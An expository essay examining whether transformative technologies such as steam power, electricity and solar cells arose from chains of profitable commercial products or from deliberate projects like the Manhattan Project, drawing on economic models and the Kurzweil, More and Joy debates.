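# Do transformative technologies come from many commercial products or from one deliberate project?

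## The claim and its three parts

A transformative technology changes how most of an economy or society works, as steam power and electricity did. Writers disagree about where such technologies come from, and two American examples suggest very different answers. The atomic bomb came from the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme that the US Army ran from 1942 for that single purpose. No single programme electrified factories. Edison's lighting company encouraged the use of electric motors because it wanted to sell current in the daytime, when few people needed lamps. Printers bought the motors because they, like clothing makers, wanted clean, steady power. Devine (1983) reports in *From Shafts to Wires* that steam engines made up around 80 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machines at the turn of the century, and that electric motors made up about 78 per cent by 1929.

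The Manhattan Project was a *deliberate project*, an effort with central direction, a single budget and a stated goal. Factory electrification took the *many-products route*, in which a transformation builds up from separate products, each with its own buyers, and nobody directs the whole. Electricity is also what economists call a *general-purpose technology*, one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries.

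Much of the argument is about money. A *business case* is a reasoned expectation that identifiable buyers will pay more for a product than it costs to develop and supply. Edison's company had one for motors because it already had the generators, so serving a few more customers by day cost it little. It did not need one for the electrified economy. The print-shop motor was a *paying next step*, meaning the nearest product on the way to a transformation that had buyers who wanted it for its own sake. Sometimes no such product exists. Then there is a *gap*, a stage of development that someone other than customers must fund because there is nothing to sell yet.

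### Who pays, and for what

Technologies differ in who pays for them, ordinary buyers or the state, and in what the people doing the work are aiming at, the next product or the transformation itself. These two differences can vary independently, which makes four cases. People often mix them up by sorting technologies into commercial ones and planned ones.

| | Aim: the next product | Aim: the transformation itself |
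|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary buyers pay** | Electric motors for factories | Count Zeppelin's passenger airships |
| **The state pays** | Berkeley Unix, an operating system | The Manhattan Project |

Zeppelin's airships were both a commercial product and a deliberate project. Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin conceived the idea of a rigid airship in 1874, patented the details in 1895 and saw his airships enter commercial service in 1910 (Bhidé, 2021, *Note on Productive Knowledge*). By the outbreak of the First World War they had carried more than 10,000 passengers. The passengers were paying for a ride, but the Count wanted to create a new way of travelling, and 36 years passed between his idea and the first commercial service.

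Berkeley Unix was the reverse. Bill Joy, who later co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, took a job with Darpa, the US defence department's research agency, to put the system on the Internet and make it reliable. The state paid for the work and got a better operating system for research computing. Joy (2000) recalled in the magazine *Wired* that he saw no robots anywhere near. Many people besides Darpa wanted the software. Economists use the term *spillover* for the benefit an invention brings to people who did not pay for it.

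The Manhattan Project is an imperfect fit for its cell in the grid, because the bomb changed war and diplomacy much more than it changed the economy. But it is the usual example. In 2009, when some American policymakers wanted a similar project for energy, the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared these programs on funding, sense of threat, clarity of goal, and type of customer. The last two criteria are close to the two questions in the grid. The bomb had one goal and the government as its customer, while federal energy research had at least three goals, which sometimes conflicted, and its eventual customers were private. Energy research had received more money in total than the Manhattan Project, $118 billion over 35 years against $22 billion over five (both in 2008 dollars), though less per year.

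Energy research also shows that a real effort can fall between the rows of the grid. The state pays for the research, and private buyers pay for whatever comes out of it.

### Three claims

The view that transformative technologies come from many commercial products combines three claims, and people who hold one tend to assume the other two without arguing for them.

The *historical claim* is a tally: past transformations mostly came by the many-products route.

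The *explanatory claim* is that this happened because each step paid for itself. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has sold speech-recognition software, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2003 that machines were getting smaller and more intelligent through "a myriad of small advances, each with their own particular economic justification". *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) uses his own software as the example. Whenever his company produced a slightly more intelligent version, sales went up. The previous version then sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not give away the one before that. A competitor that fell behind went out of business. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary; in 2000, $50 bought one with a 100,000-word vocabulary. The example illustrates well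 how sales can drive a product's improvement, but it is one vendor's account of one product, and it begins when there was already something to sell.

The *inferential claim* is that a missing business case for the whole is therefore weak evidence against a predicted transformation. It answers people like the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who gave a talk in 2004 about the Singularity, a predicted leap of machine intelligence past the human level with drastic effects on everything else. According to the Long Now Foundation (2004) summary of the talk, the idea now felt like something out of the dot-com bubble because "it has no business model". In a later version, reproduced in Edge's *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "The Singularity"*, Sterling added that no major power group wanted a Singularity either. So he had looked for both buyers and a powerful sponsor, which covers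 both rows of the grid, but only for ones who wanted the Singularity as such. He did not consider the column for people who just want the next product.

Any of the three parts can be true while the others are false. Even if most transformative technologies came from many commercial products, sales may not have covered the cost of developing them. Investors may have lost money at every stage, or the state may have paid for the research. Deliberate projects may also be rare in the record because few people attempt them, in which case profit explains less than it seems to. If most transformative technologies instead came from state projects, the inferential claim would still hold, since a government that wants a bomb will fund one without expecting a profit.

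The inferential claim can also fail even if the other two are true. Perhaps past transformations came in profitable steps, but people at the time could still see roughly what the whole would be worth. In that case, it is a bad sign if nobody can say who would pay for a predicted transformation. Or perhaps the profitable steps that start from today's products stop before they reach the predicted one.

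The inferential claim depends on comparing how often a business case was missing among the successes and among the failures. Suppose 80 per cent of the technologies that went on to transform an economy had no business case for the whole technology beforehand, and 90 per cent of the candidates that came to nothing also had none. Someone who gave a candidate even odds and then learned that it had no business case would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.9, which lowers the probability only slightly, to about 47 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the successes had lacked a business case, the probability would fall to about 18 per cent. The failures are harder to count, because few people write their histories.

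### Does each stage lead to the next?

A year before his testimony, Kurzweil had argued about this in a discussion of the Singularity with Max More, a transhumanist (someone who wants people to use technology to go beyond human limits) who also worked with businesses on coping with change. They disagreed about how reliably a technology gets from one stage to the next, and then into use.

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), Kurzweil argues that one can describe each stage of the coming change as the likely effect of the stage before it, because each stage supplies more powerful tools for making the next. He put this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential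 growth. This version leaves out buyers. Kurzweil then adds N, total spending on computing, but he assumes that N grows exponentially on its own. He therefore takes for granted that people will keep spending, which the explanatory claim is meant to explain.

Max More accepted most of the trend but doubted the timetable. He replied that technology might well improve along Kurzweil's curve, but that firms, habits and culture change slowly and delay its effects. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains showed in the productivity figures in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised to use them. He had seen companies struggle with sound customer-management software because they didn't change their procedures or their employees' incentives. He had no way to model the delay, which might be a couple of years or 20.

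Kurzweil answered that adoption was itself speeding up, and that organisations unable to change would lose out to those that could. He pointed out that some people still plough with oxen, and that this has not appreciably slowed Intel's work on microprocessors. The example is weaker than it looks, because farmers with oxen were never Intel's customers, whereas the firms More described were the ones whose purchases have to fund the next version. If a buyer must reorganise a department before a product does any good, the reorganisation adds to what the buyer spends, and a next step that looked profitable may not be. Still, More expected delay and never said the steps would stop. Their dates ended up close, with Kurzweil putting the Singularity at around 2045 and More putting it somewhere around the middle of the century.

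### Is there a single project to give up?

If nobody directs a transformation, it is hard to know whom to ask to stop it. Joy and Kurzweil debated this problem in 2000 when discussing nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Joy feared that self-copying devices would get out of control. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

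The two men largely agreed about the route. Joy, too, wrote of small advances, each sensible on its own, that accumulate into great power and danger. He observed that government laboratories had developed the twentieth century's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, while companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for clear commercial uses. He drew the gloomier conclusion that the world was going ahead with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

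Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, replied that nanotechnology is "far from a single, centralized effort". Many projects with different goals pursue it, and it results from a trend towards smaller parts throughout technology, so there is no one project to give up. In his 2003 testimony, he told Congress that the country could not relinquish nanotechnology without essentially relinquishing all technology.

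The argument relies heavily on a wide definition of nanotechnology. Kurzweil told the committee that the word had come to cover nearly any technology with key features smaller than about 100 nanometres, and that the electronics of 2003 already qualified. Nobody could have called off a field that broad. Joy feared something much narrower, something like the self-copying version of the "assembler", a molecule-scale building machine that the engineer Eric Drexler had described in 1986. Kurzweil accepted limits at that level, backing a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, against developing physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. So people can identify a particular device and decline to build it even when the field as a whole is nobody's project.

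The variety of nanotechnology doesn't settle whether there is a gap in the profitable steps toward an assembler. Joy expected molecular electronics to become enormously profitable within the decade and to draw investment into the rest of the field, but that is a guess at the next profitable step. The state was also involved, since Kurzweil gave his testimony at a hearing on a bill for nanotechnology research and development.

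### Kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show that separate profitable steps could add up to a transformation, or that they would stall, but not how often either has happened. Case histories get closer to that, but the historian chooses both the cases and the starting dates, and the starting date can change the conclusion. A history of the aeroplane that starts in 1903 is about two brothers with a good design, while one that starts in 1809, when Sir George Cayley set out the principle of the fixed wing, includes nearly a century of experiments before anyone made a controlled, powered flight.

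Statistical studies avoid hand-picked cases, but they can count only what leaves a record, such as patents and research budgets. Governments also don't hand out research money at random, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without it. Recorded forecasts show what people thought before they knew the outcome, but the ones people still cite tend to be famous successes or embarrassing failures. With artificial intelligence in 2026, anyone can track the money and the stated aims as they change, but nobody knows the outcome yet.

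Most of this is subject to *survivorship bias*, the error of judging from the technologies that succeeded and leaving out the ones that failed. Bhidé makes this point about Cayley's wing. Its principle looks obviously sound today, but at the time the whole effort could have turned out to be a fantasy, like alchemy. It could also have worked and still lost to the airship, which pioneered commercial long-haul flight and kept that market until the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

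The bias is especially a problem for the explanatory claim. A chain of commercial products ends at the first product that nobody will buy, so every product in a chain that reached the present found buyers, whether or not selling a product at each step is a reliable way to develop a technology. Kurzweil told the committee that most inventions fail, which he attributed to bad timing, and those inventions are missing from the chain. The same bias affects the case for deliberate projects. Advocates of large public programmes cite Apollo and the Manhattan Project. They have less reason to cite the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the United States created to back large fuel projects that industry would not risk, and which closed in 1986 as energy prices fell.

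## Theory: how separate products can add up, and when they cannot

Economists have several explanations for how inventions made for separate reasons can add up to a transformation. They have also explained why people may fail to make those inventions. Both sets of explanations depend on whether anyone has a reason to pay for the next step.

### New ideas from old ones

Inventors build new things largely out of old ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, in which an agricultural station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. The number of possible crosses grows much faster than the number of varieties. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. Any pair that works becomes an ingredient for later ones.

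The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a guide to models of this kind, gives an invented example. It starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1 per cent of pairs produce a new idea. That adds 49 ideas. The 149 ideas now make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and 1 per cent of those adds about 61 more. This looks like ordinary compound growth for about five rounds, then accelerates sharply, from 1.6 million new pairs in round five to 153 million in round six.

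At that point money becomes the limit. If trying out a pair costs $1 million, the American economy, which produced $21 trillion in 2020, could try 21 million pairs a year by spending its entire output on them. Round five would cost less than a tenth of that output, but round six would cost more than all of it.

*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) sets out Weitzman's version of this limit. Suppose there are H new pairs to try and a research budget of R, so each pair gets R/H. The more money a pair gets, the more likely it is to turn into something useful. When pairs are so plentiful that each gets very little, that chance is roughly proportional to the money, say p × R/H. Multiplying by the H pairs gives about p × R useful ideas, so adding more pairs no longer helps, but adding more money does.

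The models explain how inventions could build on each other without a plan, but like Kurzweil's equations, they leave out customers. Weitzman assumed that society spends a fixed share of its output on research. Tsur and Zemel let the share vary, but in their model a regulator sets it and raises the money by taxing households. Nobody in either model sells a product to pay for the next one, so neither model supports the explanatory claim that transformations happened because each step paid for itself. Tsur and Zemel also found that growth can require a minimum of capital. If two economies have the same knowledge, the richer one may keep growing while research is never worth its cost in the poorer one.

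Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) leave deliberate research out of their model. People modify or combine existing goods more or less at random, as they have for at least 200,000 years. In the model, a very long slow period is certain to end in a sudden takeoff, which Koppl and colleagues identify with the Industrial Revolution. The transformation needs neither a plan nor a profit motive. Bhidé objects that existing ideas do not usefully combine themselves. Chemists screened more than 600 compounds over more than ten years before they arrived at ibuprofen, and someone had to choose the goal and keep paying for work that could have been futile.

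Most combinations, however, are useless. When the economist Paul Romer presented this kind of arithmetic at an early seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), which recounts the exchange, treats each combination as a random draw from a range of possible productivities and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. If productivities follow a bell curve, improvements quickly become rare. Beating a technology one standard deviation above the average takes about six tries, and beating one at five standard deviations takes more than three million.

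But the number of combinations grows exponentially too, because N ingredients, each either in or out of a recipe, make 2 to the power N recipes. With some common distributions of recipe quality, the best recipe improves in proportion to N, so productivity grows steadily as long as N does. Jones's result depends on researchers being able to ignore the bad combinations without using resources on them. If testing each one took resources, progress would slow down.

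Inventors do recombine existing technologies. Jones cites patent research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, in which the share of American patents that rest on a new combination rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. Patents for commercial products and patents from state-funded research would both count towards that share.

### Inventions that raise each other's value

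Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) that improving a general-purpose technology raises customers' return from inventing uses for it, and that better uses raise the return from improving the technology. A cheaper, more reliable motor makes it worthwhile to redesign more machines around motors, and each redesigned machine gives the motor maker another reason to improve the motor. Once this loop is running, nobody has to direct it. Economists call two inventions complementary when each makes the other more valuable.

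Inventions that would be worth developing together may never be started if their inventors don't know about each other. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, considers what inventors could have known beforehand. Suppose inventions A and B each cost 10 to develop, each would earn 7 on its own, and the two together would earn an extra 8. Developing both costs 20 and brings in 22. If the two inventors know about each other and split the extra 8 equally, each earns 11 on a cost of 10, and both go ahead. But if they work in different industries and don't know about each other, each expects to earn only 7 on a cost of 10, and neither goes ahead.

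In Bresnahan's notation, A's inventor expects a payoff of V(A) − r + λkV(A,B). V(A) is what the invention earns alone, r is its cost, and V(A,B) is the extra value from having both A and B. λ is the inventor's share of that extra value, and k is the probability the inventor puts on finding a suitable B. A stronger patent raises λ, but this makes no difference if the inventor has no idea that B is possible, because k is then zero. Bresnahan adds that a broad patent for the first inventor can do harm by reducing the reward for later inventors who know more.

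The market can get around this problem when a technology has several uses. Suppose a general-purpose technology costs 10 to develop and would earn its inventor 4 on its own. One modest use, which everyone can see, would bring the inventor another 7. A second use would bring in 30, but nobody has thought of it. The modest use makes the technology worth developing, because 4 plus 7 is more than 10. Once it is on sale, people in other industries can examine it, and one of them may think of the valuable use. Bresnahan calls this a "circuitous route" and argues that business computing took it, starting from machines for scientific calculation.

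If the modest use had been worth only 5, nobody would have developed the technology, and the use worth 30 would never have appeared. So the next step can be small and have little to do with the eventual transformation, but its buyers have to cover the cost of developing it.

### Machine tools

Sometimes the general technology comes after the separate products. Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) studied American firms that built machines for cutting and shaping metal. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars sold very different things, but they all had to drill, mill and grind metal parts accurately. Rosenberg called this "technological convergence". A machine-tool firm could solve a problem for one industry and then sell the solution to the next, which might have taken years to solve it alone.

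The universal milling machine is a good example. During the American Civil War, a gunmaker in Providence, Rhode Island, needed spiral-grooved drills to make musket parts, and workers were filing the grooves by hand. Joseph Brown of Brown & Sharpe designed a machine to cut them. The machine could also cut gears and many other shapes, so the firm could sell it to manufacturers outside the gun industry.

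Bresnahan's model explains why the gunmaker's problem had to come before the general machine. Until several industries have worked on their own production methods, nobody can see what the methods have in common. A supplier can then look at what its customers already do and build one machine for all of them. Each customer in the chain paid to get a job done, which is how the many-products route should work, although the gunmaker's customer was an army at war. The mechanism also spreads solutions among industries that already exist and resemble each other, so it helps less when the next stage has no industry yet.

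### Getting cheaper by selling more

Products can also add up by making later ones cheaper. As manufacturers make more of something, they often learn to make it at lower cost, and the lower price brings in buyers who could not afford it before. The *experience curve* describes unit cost as falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) traces the idea to a 1936 paper by Wright on aeroplane production.

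If c₀ is the cost when total output is z₀, the cost at a later total z is c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−α), where α measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), and the *learning rate* is 1 − 2^(−α). At a learning rate of 20 per cent, α is about 0.32.

Suppose a product costs $100 a unit when manufacturers have made 1,000 of them, and each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20%. The cost falls to $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $51 after three. Reaching $20 takes about 7.2 doublings (0.8^d = 0.2), so total output must rise roughly 148-fold, to about 148,000 units. Along the way, the first customers need a reason to pay close to $100, the next ones $80, and so on. Nobody has to want the $20 product at the outset or know who will buy it.

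The process can fail if one group of buyers is too small. Suppose that everyone willing to pay more than $40 has bought by the time total output reaches 5,000. The unit cost is then about $60, and it will not fall to $40 until output reaches about 17,200. Someone has to make the 12,200 or so units in between at a loss, which totals about $88,000 if they sell for $40 each. After that, every sale is profitable again. The effect is the same as that of a gap, although here there is a product to sell, just not at a price that covers its cost.

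A company might pay the $88,000 itself as an investment in later profits. It would be less willing if competitors could copy what it had learned and sell at $40 without having lost anything.

### Solar cells

Solar cells are the standard example of an experience curve, and their early buyers did form a chain. The first big buyer was the space industry. When the chemical batteries on Vanguard, an early American satellite, died after 19 days, the solar cells took over. According to Invention & Technology's *Solar Power*, solar cells have since powered almost every satellite, which gave their makers a large, unexpected business. The price fell from nearly $300 a watt in 1956 to $100 in 1970, but it had to fall to about $20 for use on Earth.

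Oil companies were among the next buyers. Exxon's offshore platforms ran their warning lights and foghorns on batteries that soon wore out and were expensive to replace. WHYY's *How big oil of the past helped launch the solar industry* tells how Elliot Berman persuaded the company that solar power would be cheaper. Berman placed a $100,000 order for cells at $10 a watt with a firm that supplied the space programme. The firm agreed but couldn't deliver, because it could offer only cells that the space programme had rejected. The U.S. Department of Energy credits Berman with a design that cut the price from $100 to $20 a watt.

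The price falls by the same amount as in the worked example, but much of the fall comes from a new design and less of it from greater output. A buyer who wanted to light a platform didn't need cells fit for space. So a new kind of customer can lower the price by wanting a different product, as well as by adding to the total sold.

Offshore platforms and other remote sites were still a small market. Houses were a far larger one, but most already had cheaper electricity from the grid. Governments paid the difference. Japan subsidised rooftop systems from 1994, and a German law of 2000 made grid companies buy solar electricity at a high fixed price for 20 years. The households were private buyers, but few would have bought solar systems without the subsidies.

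Those subsidies helped to create a business that now depends on them much less. The solar market is moving from subsidy programmes to competitive contracts, according to Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026). Builders installed almost 700 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, over 15 per cent more than the year before, while investment in solar fell by 11.5 per cent, according to *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026). Investment per gigawatt therefore fell by nearly a quarter.

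The size of the learning rate depends on the years chosen, so it is not a law of nature, and it does not guarantee that any product will get cheap if people buy enough of it. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* reports from an industry roadmap that the price of solar panels fell by 26.0 per cent per doubling from 1976 to 2025, but by 40.8 per cent from 2006 to 2025. The two rates give very different results in the worked example.

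| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed to get from $100 to $20 | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 148 times |
| 26% | 5.3 | 41 times |
| 40.8% | 3.1 | 8 times |

These figures are also prices, and manufacturers sometimes sell at very low margins or at a loss. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* attributes the steep falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition. Prices then rose slightly, to about nine cents a watt at the end of 2025.

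The usual 20 per cent figure comes from early studies, and according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) their examples almost surely reflect a biased sample. Survivorship bias is a likely reason.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in cost comes from selling more. Costs might fall anyway as science and other industries advance, and the lower prices would then attract buyers. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compares two forecasts of solar panel costs, one based on total output and the other only on the passage of time. Their estimated random errors were nearly the same, at 0.145 for output and 0.153 for time. If costs fall mostly with time, a subsidy that adds buyers speeds up the fall less than the curve suggests. A missing group of buyers is also less of an obstacle, since the product may become affordable while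 nobody is buying it.

### Why firms may invest too little

So far an invention has mostly needed to be worth more than it cost. But a firm cares about the part of that value it can collect, and several economists have argued that this part is often too small.

Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), pointed out that basic research tends to produce surprises, many of them useful only in some other line of business. A firm that makes one product can use few of these surprises, so it has little reason to pay for the research. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), added that ideas are hard to sell because buyers cannot judge what an idea is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

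Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found that the complementarity that drives their loop also causes too little investment in it. Suppose an improvement to a general-purpose technology would cost its maker 10 and be worth 3 to each of six industries, or 18 in total. If the maker can charge them only half of what they gain, it collects 9 and does not make the improvement. The industries have a similar problem. When one of them invents a new use, it encourages the maker to improve the technology, which helps the other five, but they don't pay the inventor for that benefit. As a result, both the maker and the industries innovate too little and too late.

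Spillovers reduce investment and slow the loop, but they stop it only when the maker's share of the value falls below the cost, as in this example. They also help later inventors. Weitzman's pairs cost little to form because ideas spread beyond their inventors, and machine-tool makers could carry a method from one industry to another because its first user did not own it completely. A rule that let inventors collect the full value of their ideas would encourage the first step but make many later ones more expensive.

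### When no firm will go first

In *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny model poor countries that might industrialise. In their *big push* model, no firm invests unless the others do, because a modern factory is profitable only if enough people can afford its goods, and people can afford them only if other factories have raised their incomes.

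In a simplified example, each industry has 100 workers who use craft methods. Each worker makes one unit and earns 1 by selling it. A factory needs 36 workers for overheads, and every further worker makes two units. The owner must pay a wage of 1.2 because people dislike factory work, and cannot charge more than 1 because craftsmen would undercut a higher price.

If only one industry builds a factory, customers still have about 100 to spend on its goods. The factory needs 36 workers for overheads and 50 to make the 100 units. At 1.2 each, their wages come to 103.2, so the owner loses 3.2. If every industry builds a factory, each one employs all 100 workers in its industry and makes 128 units. Wages come to 120 and profits to 8, which gives people the 128 they need to buy everything. In this example, factories become profitable once about 44 per cent of industries have them.

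The trap in this example depends on the higher factory wage. If factories could hire at a wage of 1, the lone owner would spend 86, earn 100 and go ahead without waiting for anyone. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny showed that other firms' profits alone cannot create the trap. Something else must spread the benefits, such as higher wages or a railway that covers its costs only if many factories use it. A firm that can sell abroad may escape the trap, because its foreign customers' incomes do not depend on neighbouring firms.

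A government could solve the problem by building or subsidising many factories at once, which would make industrialisation a deliberate project. But the model does not require one. If every owner expected the others to build, all of them would build. The owners need some reason to expect this, and a credible announcement might be enough.

### Crossing a gap

Together, the arguments imply that separate commercial products can add up to a transformative technology if each step toward it is profitable. When a step isn't, this route stalls unless someone funds that step without expecting sales to cover the cost.

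That someone is often a government, but Count Zeppelin spent decades on airships before he had a passenger. Investors may also pay by mistake. Bresnahan notes that inventors who are too optimistic about finding a partner invention have a stronger incentive to go ahead, although he leaves them out of his model. Bhidé thinks persisting with a new technology always takes something of a leap of faith, because nobody can calculate the odds. A company can also cross a gap for ordinary commercial reasons if it foresees later sales and expects to keep enough of them.

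What kind of help would work depends on why the gap exists. For solar panels, governments only had to pay part of the price and let manufacturers decide how to make them. A big push requires many investments at about the same time. Helping is hardest when nobody, including planners, knows what the valuable use will be. Bresnahan argues that in such cases the knowledge is scattered among people who have no reason to talk to each other, and that gathering it could cost more than it is worth. A state can still help by paying for something it wants for other reasons, as armies and space agencies did.

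A stall can also end by itself. An invention that is unprofitable today may be profitable in 20 years, because incomes have grown or progress in another industry has made it cheaper to develop. The gap then delays the transformation, much as More expected slow-moving companies to delay it.

### What the models take for granted

In Bresnahan's formula, whether anyone takes the next step depends on what an invention would earn alone, how much a partner would add and how likely the inventor thinks it is that the partner exists. Historians can estimate some of these quantities afterwards, but the inventor usually could not have known them.

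Small changes in the assumptions also produce very different outcomes. In models like Weitzman's, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, rise without limit if they become easier to combine, or stay steady in between, even though the possible pairs of ideas are counted the same way in each case.

Many models also start after the hardest part, which is getting the technology to work. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the traditional theory of general-purpose technologies does not explain where they come from, mainly because they are difficult to model except as arriving from outside the model. A theory that starts with a working steam engine can explain how it spread, but not who should have paid to develop it.

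The condition can be made to fit any outcome if people apply it carelessly. Someone must have paid at every stage of a technology that succeeded, and there must have been a point at which nobody paid for one that failed, so it is easy to look back and call the payments sales and the missing payment a gap. Testing the condition requires finding out who the buyers were at each stage, what they thought they were buying, and whether the price covered the cost. Bresnahan similarly says of his own model that only close historical study of what people knew at each stage can show how much it matters.

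## Case histories: steam power and electricity

Historians know a good deal about who bought steam engines and electric motors, and why. Nearly every product in both histories had customers who wanted it for its own sake, although quite a few of the people who financed them lost money.

### Pumps, mills and railways

Steam engines began as pumps for flooded mines. Thomas Savery's, from around 1700, could suck water up only about 20 feet. Thomas Newcomen's, from the early 1710s, used a piston in a cylinder. Steam filled the cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which lifted a pump rod at the other end of a beam. Mine owners paid for the engine, plus a royalty of up to £350 a year to the syndicate that held the patent. Engineers had built about a hundred engines by the time the patent expired in 1733. Many buyers mined coal, so fuel cost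 them little.

The Newcomen engine wasted fuel because each stroke cooled the cylinder, which then had to be reheated. In 1769 James Watt patented an improvement that kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Watt's engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, against about 30 for the older design (Crafts 2003, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*). John Roebuck, an ironmaster with flooded coal pits, paid for Watt's early work and went bankrupt before there was an engine to sell. Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer, took over Roebuck's share, and the first successful engine ran in 1775. Boulton and Watt charged customers a third of the value of the coal they saved, so a mine owner could work out from the coal bill whether an engine was worthwhile.

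Boulton also anticipated the next market. In 1781 he wrote to Watt that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "steam mill mad", and pressed him for an engine that could turn a wheel. Watt produced one, then improved it so that steam pushed the piston both ways, which made the motion smooth enough for spinning cotton. The firm also made the horsepower a standard unit. Cotton spinners reckoned that one horsepower drove 100 spindles, so they could compare steam with water before they bought. But Boulton didn't look beyond the market for engines that drove mills. When William Murdoch, an employee, built a model steam carriage in the 1780s, Boulton talked him out of patenting it.

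Historians have since listed every eighteenth-century British engine they could trace. On average across counties, Newcomen engines took 68 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their estimated eventual number, while Watt engines took 18 years. Between 1775 and 1800, counties with expensive coal installed about 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer Watt engines than otherwise similar counties with cheap coal. Engines that used less fuel spread steam power beyond the coalfields, but not everywhere.

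Richard Trevithick's high-pressure engine, from about 1800, had no condenser and released its used steam into the air. It was smaller and cheaper to install than Watt's engine but burned about 25 per cent more coal, as Nuvolari reports in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*. The extra coal made it a poor choice for a mill with room for a more efficient engine, but it was compact enough to propel itself. Its buyers included colliery owners, who already used horses to haul coal along rails.

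The first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. Private shareholders paid for it and for most of the railways that followed. By 1855 the capital in British railways equalled 30 per cent of a year's national output, and many people who bought shares in the 1840s boom had lost money. The British government was an early customer for steamships, and from 1840 it paid Samuel Cunard to carry the Atlantic mail on them because it wanted letters to arrive faster.

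### How little steam added, and how late

Crafts measured steam's effect with growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam contributed in two ways. The first was growth in steam horsepower per worker, weighted by the share of national income that came from steam engines. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew 3.9 per cent a year and the income share was 2.2 per cent, which gives a contribution of about 0.09 percentage points a year. The second was the saving from cheaper power. A horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in constant prices. On roughly 9.66 million horsepower, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output, which adds about 0.05 points a year over the 40 years.

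| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steam in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Contribution to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year.*

Even at its peak, steam added less to annual productivity growth than computers and telecoms did in the United States between 1974 and 1990. They added 0.68 percentage points a year, and economists at the time were puzzled that computers did so little for productivity. Steam was slow to raise productivity mainly because it was expensive. A horsepower in a Lancashire mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Steam did not match water power until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital.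 High-pressure engines became worthwhile in textile mills only in the 1840s, when boilers improved.

These figures leave out spillovers. Steadier engines may have allowed bigger factories and denser towns after 1850, and Crafts thinks counting such effects would strengthen the finding that steam's main impact came late. Without steam, investors would have put their money into something else, so the figures also do not measure how much slower Britain would have grown.

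Crafts estimated in a working paper that Watt's engine had its main effect about 80 years after its invention. In the published article, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he put the peak at about a hundred years after the invention. Watt's patent had lapsed half a century before that peak, so even a perfect forecast of steam's effect on the economy would have added almost nothing to the business case for Watt's firm.

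### From arc lamps to streetcars

Electricity's first large market was street lighting. From the late 1870s, Charles Brush and others sold towns and big shops arc lamps, which made light by passing current across a gap between two carbon rods. The lamps were far too bright for living rooms, where gas lighting dominated.

Before designing an electrical rival to gas lighting, Thomas Edison studied how the gas companies distributed their product, who bought it and what it cost, according to EPRI Journal (1979). The biggest problem was the price of copper wire. Suppose a lamp needs 100 watts. At 10 volts it draws 10 amps, and at 100 volts it draws 1 amp. Heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the 10-volt lamp wastes 100 times as much power in the same wire, or needs 100 times as much copper to keep the loss the same. Edison therefore needed a high-resistance filament, 100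 ohms in this example instead of 1, for a lamp that made commercial sense only as part of a network.

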